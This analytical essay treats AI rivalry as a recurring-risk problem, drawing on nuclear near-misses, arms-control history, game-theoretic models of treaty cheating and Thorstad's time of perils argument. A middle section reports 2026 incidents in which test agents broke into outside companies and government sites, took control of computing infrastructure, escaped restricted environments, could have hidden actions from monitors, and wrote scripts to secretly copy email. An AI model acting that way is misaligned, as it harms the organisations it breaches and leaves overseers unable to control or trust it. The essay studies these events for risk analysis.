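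The formula also treats near-misses as independent events, but the nuclear ones came in clusters. Four of the 13 in Lewis and colleagues' list happened in October and November 1962, and two more in the autumn of 1983. On the day B-59 surfaced, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles that each pilot was physically able to fire by himself. A mistake like that is much more dangerous in a crisis, when the other side already expects an attack, so the outcomes of ten false alarms in quiet years are weak evidence of how an eleventh would end during a war scare.

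The estimate falls with every near-miss people survive. The formula gives 1 in 22 after 20 near-misses and 1 in 100 after 98. People who keep surviving will therefore become more confident whether or not the danger has fallen.

### When near-misses can go on for ever

The danger itself falls only if people learn from their accidents. Suppose that each near-miss has a 5% chance of being fatal and nobody learns anything. The chance of surviving 13 near-misses is 51%. It drops to 49% after 14 and about 0.6% after 100.

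Now suppose people learn enough from each near-miss to make the next one a fifth less dangerous. The chances of death are then 5%, 4%, 3.2% and so on, which never add up to more than 25%. The chance of surviving forever is about 78%, so the rivalry can last even if near-misses never stop.

More than half of the total danger comes from the first four near-misses, before people have had much practice.

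Lessons can also fade. If the officials who remember the accidents retire after every ten near-misses, and their successors start again at a 5% risk of disaster, each set of ten carries about a 20% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through 100 near-misses is about 10%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further near-misses. New technology can have the same effect, because experience with one kind of system may be useless for the next. The American warning centre changed its rules about evidence in 1980 after the training tape incident, but those changes wouldn't have fixed a faulty chip.

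How often near-misses happen also matters, because investigating them takes time. If each lesson takes effect before the next near-miss, the chance of surviving for ever is the same whether near-misses come once a decade or once a month. But if five happen at each level of danger before the repairs are ready, that chance falls from 78% to 28%. This could easily happen with AI, because developers can run thousands of copies of a faulty system at once and may need months to find out what the copies did.

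### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. OpenAI later said the models' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

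Other developers soon found their own incidents, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown its Claude models breaking into three organisations. Meta reported in early August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

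*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on American government websites over the summer. The known consequences were limited. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agents took information that was already public and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Some other cases were more serious. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and Inc. Russia reports that some of the incidents behind the lawsuit involved employees' personal data. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large developer faces the same risks.

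There is no agreed count. The lawsuit mentions at least 80 incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Parekh quotes a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. As with nuclear false alarms, the number depends mostly on how serious an event has to be to count.

The formula for ten near-misses isn't useful here because its result depends so heavily on the length of the record. If we took the record of such capable agents to be about a year long, the formula would give roughly an even chance of catastrophe in the coming year. We can learn almost nothing about the agents from that figure, because it comes from the short record and the prior.

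### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI halted some of its training after the July attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then temporarily stopped part of its own training. In September, OpenAI paused a second time and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Condon links that pause to the government websites, while *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet.

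OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

This is some evidence of learning. OpenAI said it contained the September incident, and it searched for weaknesses before another accident could expose them. But it was mostly checking its own work. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the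 repairs.

Anthropic's next delay was longer. On 30 November it postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

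None of these pauses set a company back very far. Eleven days is less than a tenth of a four-month lead. Six weeks is a more serious delay, since a record-setting model has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, but Anthropic was ahead when it decided to wait. The companies have shown that they will stop briefly to repair something, but they haven't had to decide whether to stop for a year and fall behind.

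### Near-misses or smaller accidents

Russell calls the July events a "significant loss of control". The United Nations' scientific panel on AI considers control lost when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Russell's description seems right in that sense, because for several days nobody at OpenAI was stopping those agents.

But losing control of an AI system for a few days is far from a global catastrophe, which would require several failures in a row. The agents would have to escape from their test, stay out of reach when people tried to shut them down, gain the means to do enormous harm, and then do it. In July the first failure happened, and the second may have happened for a few days. There is no public evidence that the third or fourth was close. By that standard, these were serious accidents but not near-misses of a global catastrophe, and they were more like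 a break-in at a missile base by people with no interest in the missiles than like the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

That comparison is only partly reassuring, because it matters why the later failures didn't happen. The engineers' barriers, such as isolating the test and watching the agents, failed or worked slowly. The damage seems to have stayed small because the agents were pursuing a fairly harmless goal and weren't capable of doing much worse. Developers can't count on either being true of the next generation of systems, and they are working hard to make those systems more capable.

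Each incident could become more dangerous even while security improves. Suppose better isolation halves the chance that an agent escapes, but a stronger agent is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe once it is out. The overall chance of a catastrophe would then double, even though there would be half as many escapes.

Some fixes for known weaknesses may also cause new accidents. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to someone who wasn't authorised to see it. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

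### When small accidents add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an incident may have lasting effects even after people have dealt with it, which the discussion so far has not considered. Most writers on AI catastrophe imagine a *decisive* event, such as a superintelligence taking over. Kasirzadeh describes an *accumulative* path, on which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse for good.

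The argument draws on the study of power grids and financial markets. When one part of a network fails, it puts extra strain on its neighbours, some of them fail too, and the failures can feed back into each other. Past some threshold, a small disturbance brings down the whole network. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which AI-written propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit millions of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave society unable to agree on what is happening or organise a response.

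The scenario is a thought experiment, so it can show that such a collapse is conceivable but not that it is likely. Societies also repair themselves. Companies replace stolen passwords, and voters throw out governments that let things get too bad. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but expects society to grow more fragile overall in the scenario. The main dispute is whether real societies would follow that trend.

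If near-misses did lasting damage that made later ones more dangerous, a good early record would be especially misleading. Suppose the first incident has a 0.1% chance of setting off a collapse, and each incident makes the next 10% more likely to set one off. The chance of getting through the first 20 is about 94%, and people could reasonably feel that they were managing. The chance of getting through the first 50 is about 30%, compared with about 95% if the incidents did no lasting damage.

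The AI incidents of 2026 offer a small example of how connections between systems can spread both a failure and its remedy. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that several popular kinds of web software use. Programmers had corrected the underlying code in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. One mistake had left many unrelated systems open to attack for months. Once it was discovered, people could repair all of those systems with one correction.

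Learning and lasting damage can happen together. If people learn enough from each near-miss to cut the next one's danger by a fifth, but the damage it leaves raises that danger by a quarter, the two effects cancel. In a rivalry where the danger starts at 5%, it then stays at 5% for every near-miss, and the chance of surviving them all again falls below one half at the fourteenth.

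## Whether rivals can bind themselves

Rivals who keep having accidents have a reason to agree on limits. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down, and the American and Chinese presidents began to discuss safeguards. But a government will hold back only if it believes its rival is holding back too, and governments often break promises that become inconvenient.

### What an agreement needs

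Rivals can bind themselves only if both sides see a similar danger. A government that puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand will regard any limit as an advantage for its rival.

Rivals also have to discover a breach before the cheater benefits from it. Finding a secret training run a year late is of little use if the resulting system is already running the cheater's army. The cheater also has to lose something when caught. Between great powers, the usual penalty is that the other side abandons the agreement too, which only deters a government that wants the agreement to continue.

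An agreement must also survive changes of government. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in its 2015 nuclear deal, but a new American president withdrew from it in 2018. New technology can also make a treaty ineffective even when everyone obeys it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers without limiting how many warheads each missile could carry, so both put more warheads on their missiles. An AI agreement that capped only computing power could fail in the same way, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

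### Inspecting the chips

Most plans for detecting a breach start with chips, because training the strongest models takes huge numbers of chips that few factories can make. Inspectors would have to check that companies use their declared data centres as they claim, and that nobody has a large undeclared one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025), an Oxford report, describes workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement. It offers much less hope of verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, where governments would strongly resist inspection.

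In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or block forbidden work, and it would disable itself if tampered with. Two blocs that distrusted each other's engineers could each supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

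Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory slipped 100 doctored devices past the other checks, this test would have only about a 10% chance of catching at least one. The chance would rise to 63% with 1,000 doctored devices and to over 99% with 5,000. The test is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than theft, since a spy may need only one doctored device to smuggle out a finished model.

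If the processors only report what the chips do, both sides still own vast numbers of unrestricted chips. They could turn all of them to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapsed. Processors that block such work avoid this problem, but a state that secretly found a way around them could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

The rules would need regular updates as AI changed. If old rules expired and every major power had to approve the new ones, any one power could halt AI development everywhere. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because developers could proceed only with the consent of all the major powers.

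### When cheating pays

In their appendix, Aarne and Petrie work out when two blocs would keep an agreement they had already made. They give a value of 1 to the situation in which both keep it. U is the value of winning an AI race, P is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both, and p is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins. Losing the race is worth nothing, the same as catastrophe. A bloc that trusts its rival to keep the agreement has no reason to cheat if

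U × (1 − P) × p < 1

Suppose winning is worth U = 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is P = 10%. Then U × (1 − P) is 1.35, and cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat's chance of winning, p, is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74. Fast detection should keep p close to 0.5, because the other side can respond before the cheat has built much of a lead.

| Value of winning | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Cheating pays if the cheat's chance of winning is above |
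|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

In the last row, a side gains by cheating even if the other notices at once and the two are evenly matched in the race that follows, so better inspection can't make such an agreement hold.

So a great deal depends on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable. A state that valued land and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, and one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. President Trump sounded closer to the first kind in November, when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

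Aarne and Petrie's appendix mistakenly says that cheating is never worthwhile, however likely the cheat is to win, once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/U, where U is the value of winning. Their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U. The two formulas agree when U is 2, and the slip doesn't affect the 0.74. But when U is 4, the printed formula gives 25% and the correct one 75%. With a 30% chance of catastrophe, the printed formula would then imply that cheating is never worthwhile, although it would be for anyone with more than a 36% chance of winning.

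Defeat by a human rival also counts the same as catastrophe in the model, an assumption Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. States that can tolerate defeat are harder to hold to an agreement. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 0.74 would fall to 0.61.

A more serious gap is that the condition applies only to a state that is sure its rival isn't cheating. Suppose each side suspects that the other may be about to cheat, and that they would have equal chances of winning if both cheated at once. Using the example's values of 1.5 and 10%, a state with a 60% chance of winning by cheating first should keep the agreement if it thinks its rival is at least 42% likely to keep it. If cheating first would give it a 70% chance of winning, it needs to be at least 83% sure of its rival. Both cases meet Aarne and Petrie's condition, but a rumour could be enough to break the second agreement. Governments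 therefore have good reason to pay for faster detection even when the chance of winning by cheating first seems well below the 0.74 threshold.

Safer technology can weaken restraint here, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If winning is worth 2 and researchers reduce the chance of catastrophe from 33% to 5%, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.53.

Much of the evidence of cheating would be ambiguous. A state might refuse a single inspection, or study how to defeat the processors without using what it learned. If rivals discovered one secret data centre, they would wonder how many others there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government caught cheating could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while.

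### Appeals and a voluntary accord

Nobody has yet tried anything this strict with AI. The 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay of that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, were both appeals. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), while Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world.

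Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived, but they can't easily tell how much the evaluators see. METR's heavily cut report on Anthropic shows how much a company can still keep from the public. The companies' pauses since the summer didn't depend on any agreement, so each company could resume whenever it liked.

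Coordinating the pace of development is legally risky for American companies. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing these companies of colluding to "pace" AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies therefore risk penalties for making an agreement that would itself need penalties to enforce it. Congress could change this by exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

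The appeals also leave open who would be ahead during a slowdown. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. A company can sincerely want both a slower race and an American lead. But officials in Beijing who read the paper could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted a slowdown that kept China behind.

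On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to control what its models can do during training and use, and to have an internal team run the controls, an outside auditor test them and an independent board committee oversee everything. The accord is voluntary, and it mentions legislation only to say that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

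CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form its team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Outsiders will soon be able to see which companies have hired an auditor, but nothing announced so far requires the companies to publish what the auditors find.

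Even full compliance wouldn't slow the race, because the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may build. Compliance could still make each step safer, and a company that already has an auditor would find a later law easier to obey. President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023, and American companies have raced ever since. Congress is now considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and outside evaluation.

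### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before their presidents met in September 2026, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports, based on the White House's account, that they also agreed to a regular dialogue that would meet by November.

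It isn't clear whether the dialogue met on time. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the reports of that summit don't mention a separate session where officials compared testing methods, so the dialogue met on time only if the leaders' own conversation counts.

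Bessent announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control", according to the Chinese news agency's account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

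This promise would be very hard to verify even if the presidents had written it down. It concerns weapons, the area where Harack expects the most resistance to inspection, and an inspector would have to judge what went on in a commander's mind. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a machine's list of targets takes part in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

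The channel for reporting incidents looks more likely to last. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept it through every later quarrel because they gave up almost nothing by keeping it. But each side decides what to report, and the channel doesn't limit what either may build.

Neither government has offered to slow down. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", in which the United States "must stay ahead". Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two governments could still build on a small agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after setting up their hotline. But they don't yet share a view of the danger. Trump told his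 hosts that AI was "almost completely good", and he opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the most detailed path from rivalry to a joint order, in a scenario that presents what the group calls Plan A. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that anyone will follow it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

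The plan in *AI 2040* begins with a verified deal against runaway "intelligence explosions", as Rodriguez and Cox put it after interviewing the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. A consortium of countries then develops AI together. Researchers publish their work, so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough and no government can secretly train a shared model to be loyal to that government. In 2035 the consortium has AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and it studies these systems for at least five years before building anything stronger. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes the result as a treaty on computing power that replaces laboratories' voluntary promises.

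Each side also keeps its newest computers where the other could destroy them. A government that broke the deal to get ahead could then lose the computers it needed to keep its lead. This penalty is clever because it doesn't require a world court. But exposed computers could also tempt a government to strike first, because it might destroy its rival's computers and keep its own.

*AI 2040* puts the chance that a secret project stays hidden and wins at less than 10% in its scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. In Aarne and Petrie's model, whether cheating is worthwhile depends on what happens after the other side finds the project. If discovery leads to an even race, a cheat with a 10% chance of winning in secret wins about 55% of the time overall. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a cheat needs a 74% chance of winning to break even if winning is worth 1.5 times as much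 as complying, but only about 55% if it is worth twice as much. The conclusion in *AI 2040* therefore depends on the threat to the cheat's computers as well as on good inspectors. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain very uncertain.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain by signing and running a secret project whatever happened, because the agreement would slow America down. That slowdown may give China a reason to sign, but not to cheat, because keeping the agreement would slow America just as much without the risk of discovery.

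Bargaining is a bigger problem. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger doesn't settle which country keeps the lead. *AI 2040* gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington may find unacceptable. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

The two countries should in principle be able to find a bargain. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth 1.5, the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Racing is then worth 1.08 to the United States and 0.27 to China, so the United States would refuse an equal agreement. But China could offer the United States 10% more than an equal share and still be far better off than in a race. The hard part is finding a form of payment that doesn't also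 give the United States the power to demand more later. Money or trade might work, but a permanent lead in AI would give the United States that power, and its promise not to use it would be unenforceable.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while people kept using existing AI. Such an agreement would be simpler to explain than ten years of joint development. But a country would gain more by secretly breaking a stricter halt. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might give it little advantage against a consortium with many millions, but could be decisive if everyone else had scrapped theirs.

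### Disarming the nuclear states

Matolcsi's main objection to *AI 2040* is that it doesn't explain how the threat of nuclear attack disappears. For most of the scenario, countries keep their armies and missiles. By the end, they have handed power to AI systems they trust and are dividing up space together, and nobody seems to worry that a Russian president might launch a nuclear attack. *AI 2040* does say that nuclear powers would receive compensation and that Russia would get a share of the benefits, but Matolcsi thinks it too optimistic to assume that all nine nuclear states would accept.

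History suggests that a government that still fears its neighbours will want something stronger than a promise before it disarms. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It did so as the Cold War ended and its government prepared to give up power, so its leaders had lost most of their reasons for keeping the bomb.

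The consortium could offer to protect a country that disarmed, or threaten one that refused. A country that accepted protection would have to trust the consortium's AI for as long as the arrangement lasted. Threatening a country that can still retaliate risks the war that the plan is supposed to prevent. *AI 2040* could avoid this choice by leaving the weapons in place, but then there would still be rival nuclear powers in 2040, with much better AI.

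The plan also requires unusual political patience. One commenter on the project's announcement observes that American leaders would have to accept the project's whole view of AI by 2028, in a country where politicians mostly treat AI and China as separate subjects. Matolcsi thinks five or ten years of studying the most advanced systems is too short for ordinary people to understand and consent to what comes next, since it covers only about two election cycles. But a longer pause would have to survive more elections, and any of them could bring in a government that wanted to withdraw from it.

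### What arms control achieved

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. Countries have been making such deals for more than a century, with mixed results.

| Agreement | What it restricted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
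| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
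| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used such weapons after joining |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear warheads | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The bans on biological and chemical weapons have lasted partly because most armies have little use for weapons that are hard to aim and can harm their own side. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because it suits the strongest states, which keep their bombs while others promise not to build any. Nearly all the limits on the weapons that mattered most to the rivalry between Washington and Moscow have ended. Frontier AI is more like those weapons than like poison gas, because rival governments expect it to make them richer as well as stronger.

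The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, employed tens of thousands of people to break it. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors watched soldiers destroy the banned missiles. But when the United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and no authority could settle the dispute.

Still, the collapse of these treaties hasn't led to nuclear war. While they lasted, they made each side's forces easier to predict and let both sides avoid building weapons they would otherwise have felt they needed. An AI agreement that lasted 15 years and then failed could be worth having for similar reasons, especially if researchers used the time well.

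### Treaties that end a contest

Some agreements are no longer needed because the parties have stopped being rivals. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to keep almost all warships off the Great Lakes. Either could leave on six months' notice, but for more than a century neither has had a reason to. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, and neither built a bomb. These agreements were no stricter than New START, but each country's fear of the other faded, along with any interest in cheating.

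A treaty between lasting rivals survives only if both sides prefer it at every renewal, though their strength, leaders and technology keep changing. If it comes up for renewal every ten years and each renewal has a 90% chance of success, it has a 35% chance of lasting a century and no chance of lasting forever. Both sides know this, so they keep their engineers ready for when it ends.

A treaty's lapse need not lead to catastrophe, because the rivals can negotiate another. Suppose treaties last 100 years on average and the gaps between them last ten. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year under a treaty and 1% a year in the gaps, it averages about 0.18% a year. The chance of surviving a typical century is then about 83%, compared with 37% if there were never a treaty.

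But the gaps between treaties could be much more dangerous than an ordinary race. Once an AI agreement ended, both sides could apply decades of unused chips and ideas at once. If this raised the hazard rate in the gaps to 5% a year, the chance of surviving a typical century would fall to about 58%, even with a treaty in force more than 90% of the time.

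## What follows if no end can be assumed

A treaty that lapses from time to time leaves its members in recurring danger. Many people who work on AI risk assume instead that humanity has to get through one dangerous period and can then expect a very long future. If they are right, hardly anything is more valuable than slightly improving the odds of surviving it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad works out what happens to this argument if the danger never ends.

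### The value of a safer century

Thorstad starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as dangerous as before, the gain is exactly f × v, whether r is large or small.

To see why, let W be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, so

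W = (1 − r)(v + W)

Solving this gives v + W = v/r, which is what surviving the century is worth. Removing a fraction f of the risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

If the risk is 20% a century, surviving is worth 5v. Removing a tenth of the risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving, which is worth 0.1v. If the risk is 2%, surviving is worth 50v, but removing a tenth of the risk adds only 0.2 points, so the gain is again 0.1v. A higher estimate of the risk therefore doesn't make removing a tenth of it more valuable, because the chance of surviving rises by more but surviving is worth less.

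A gain of 0.1v is still enormous, equal to ten years of life for everyone on Earth. It would justify a lot of work on AI safety even if nobody cared about the distant future. But projects with tiny effects have little value in the model. With eight billion people alive, v is about 800 billion years of life, so a project that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more than that.

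The result changes if later centuries are better than this one. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.5v if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, adds cubic growth, which might occur if settlers spread through space in every direction. The gain is then 60.5v, even though the danger never ends. But that figure holds only if the expansion starts at once. If it starts in a thousand years, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving to begin it.

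### How much depends on an ending

Thorstad next supposes that the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good. If V is the value of the safe future that follows, removing a fraction f of the first century's risk is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

The first part, the extra life people can expect during the dangerous period, is at most f × v. The second part, the improved chance of reaching safety, accounts for nearly all of any astronomical value.

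Suppose the risk is 20% a century and eventually falls to 0.01%. The safe future is then worth about 10,000v. If the danger lasts two centuries, removing a tenth of the first century's risk raises the chance of surviving that century by two percentage points. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the second century, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points, which is worth about 160v. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to reach safety, whatever happens in the first.

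| How long the danger lasts | Gain from removing a tenth of the first century's risk | Gain from removing a tenth of the risk in every dangerous century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160v | 324v |
| 10 centuries | 27v | 301v |
| 50 centuries | 0.10v | 0.90v |
| For ever | 0.10v | 0.56v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it only for a weekend, with a long and happy life to look forward to afterwards, and should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second faces it for a whole year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

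How far the danger falls matters as much as how long it lasts. If the later risk is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the 160v becomes 16v. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table both give 16v.) Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.01% a century. To get the full 160v, people would therefore have to eliminate nearly all of the danger they create themselves, and rivals who only became more careful would fall far short of that.

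### A small chance that the danger ends

This argument doesn't require certainty that the danger will end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it lasts two centuries and a 90% chance that it lasts forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 160v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 16v, almost all of which comes from the less likely case, where the danger ends.

A much smaller chance could be enough if the later world were even safer. One reader of Thorstad's work thought a permanent risk of 0.01% per century was absurdly high, because it would make surviving for ten billion years practically impossible and because engineers have made aeroplanes and satellites far more reliable than the first ones. If the later risk were one in a billion per century, the 160v would become 16 million v, and even a one-in-a-million chance of that future would be worth 16v.

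Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but argues that several doubts together could undo the case for the distant future. If someone thinks the best work on the distant future is 10^15 times as valuable as the best work on present problems, giving the time of perils hypothesis a one in 100,000 chance of being true reduces that to 10^10. Doubts about the right moral theory might divide it by another ten, and the possibility that the future will be bad might do the same. After enough such doubts, there may be no advantage left.

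Thorstad also thinks the time of perils hypothesis deserves a low probability until someone argues for it. It requires the danger to have risen recently, to fall soon to almost nothing and then to stay there forever. Few quantities behave like that, and Thorstad suggests that without an argument people might give it less than one chance in a million. One reader thought it far too confident to give such low probabilities, and offered to bet $1 against Thorstad's $2,000 that within ten years Thorstad would think the hypothesis more likely than not. The reader also argued that the surprising part is how high the risk is now, and that once we accept this, a return to normal is no stranger than a permanent change. Someone who survives being shot at, for example, usually goes back to their ordinary risk of death.

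That seems a good objection to odds as long as one in a million. It doesn't justify much confidence in the strong version of the hypothesis, though, because a person who has been shot at can be shot at again. Thorstad similarly points out that the danger to humanity might fall a great deal within 200 years and then rise again every so often. If one century in every 100 carried a 20% risk, the safe future in the table would fall from about 10,000v to 478v, and the 160v would fall to about 8v.

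Researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that compares ways of doing good, have built a wider model that includes such flare-ups. Their paper *How bad would human extinction be?* describes 20 combinations of how risk and value might change over time. In some of them humanity passes through several "great filters", periods of unusually high risk, and the time of perils is the special case with only one. Protecting humanity from extinction is astronomically valuable in only some of the 20 combinations.

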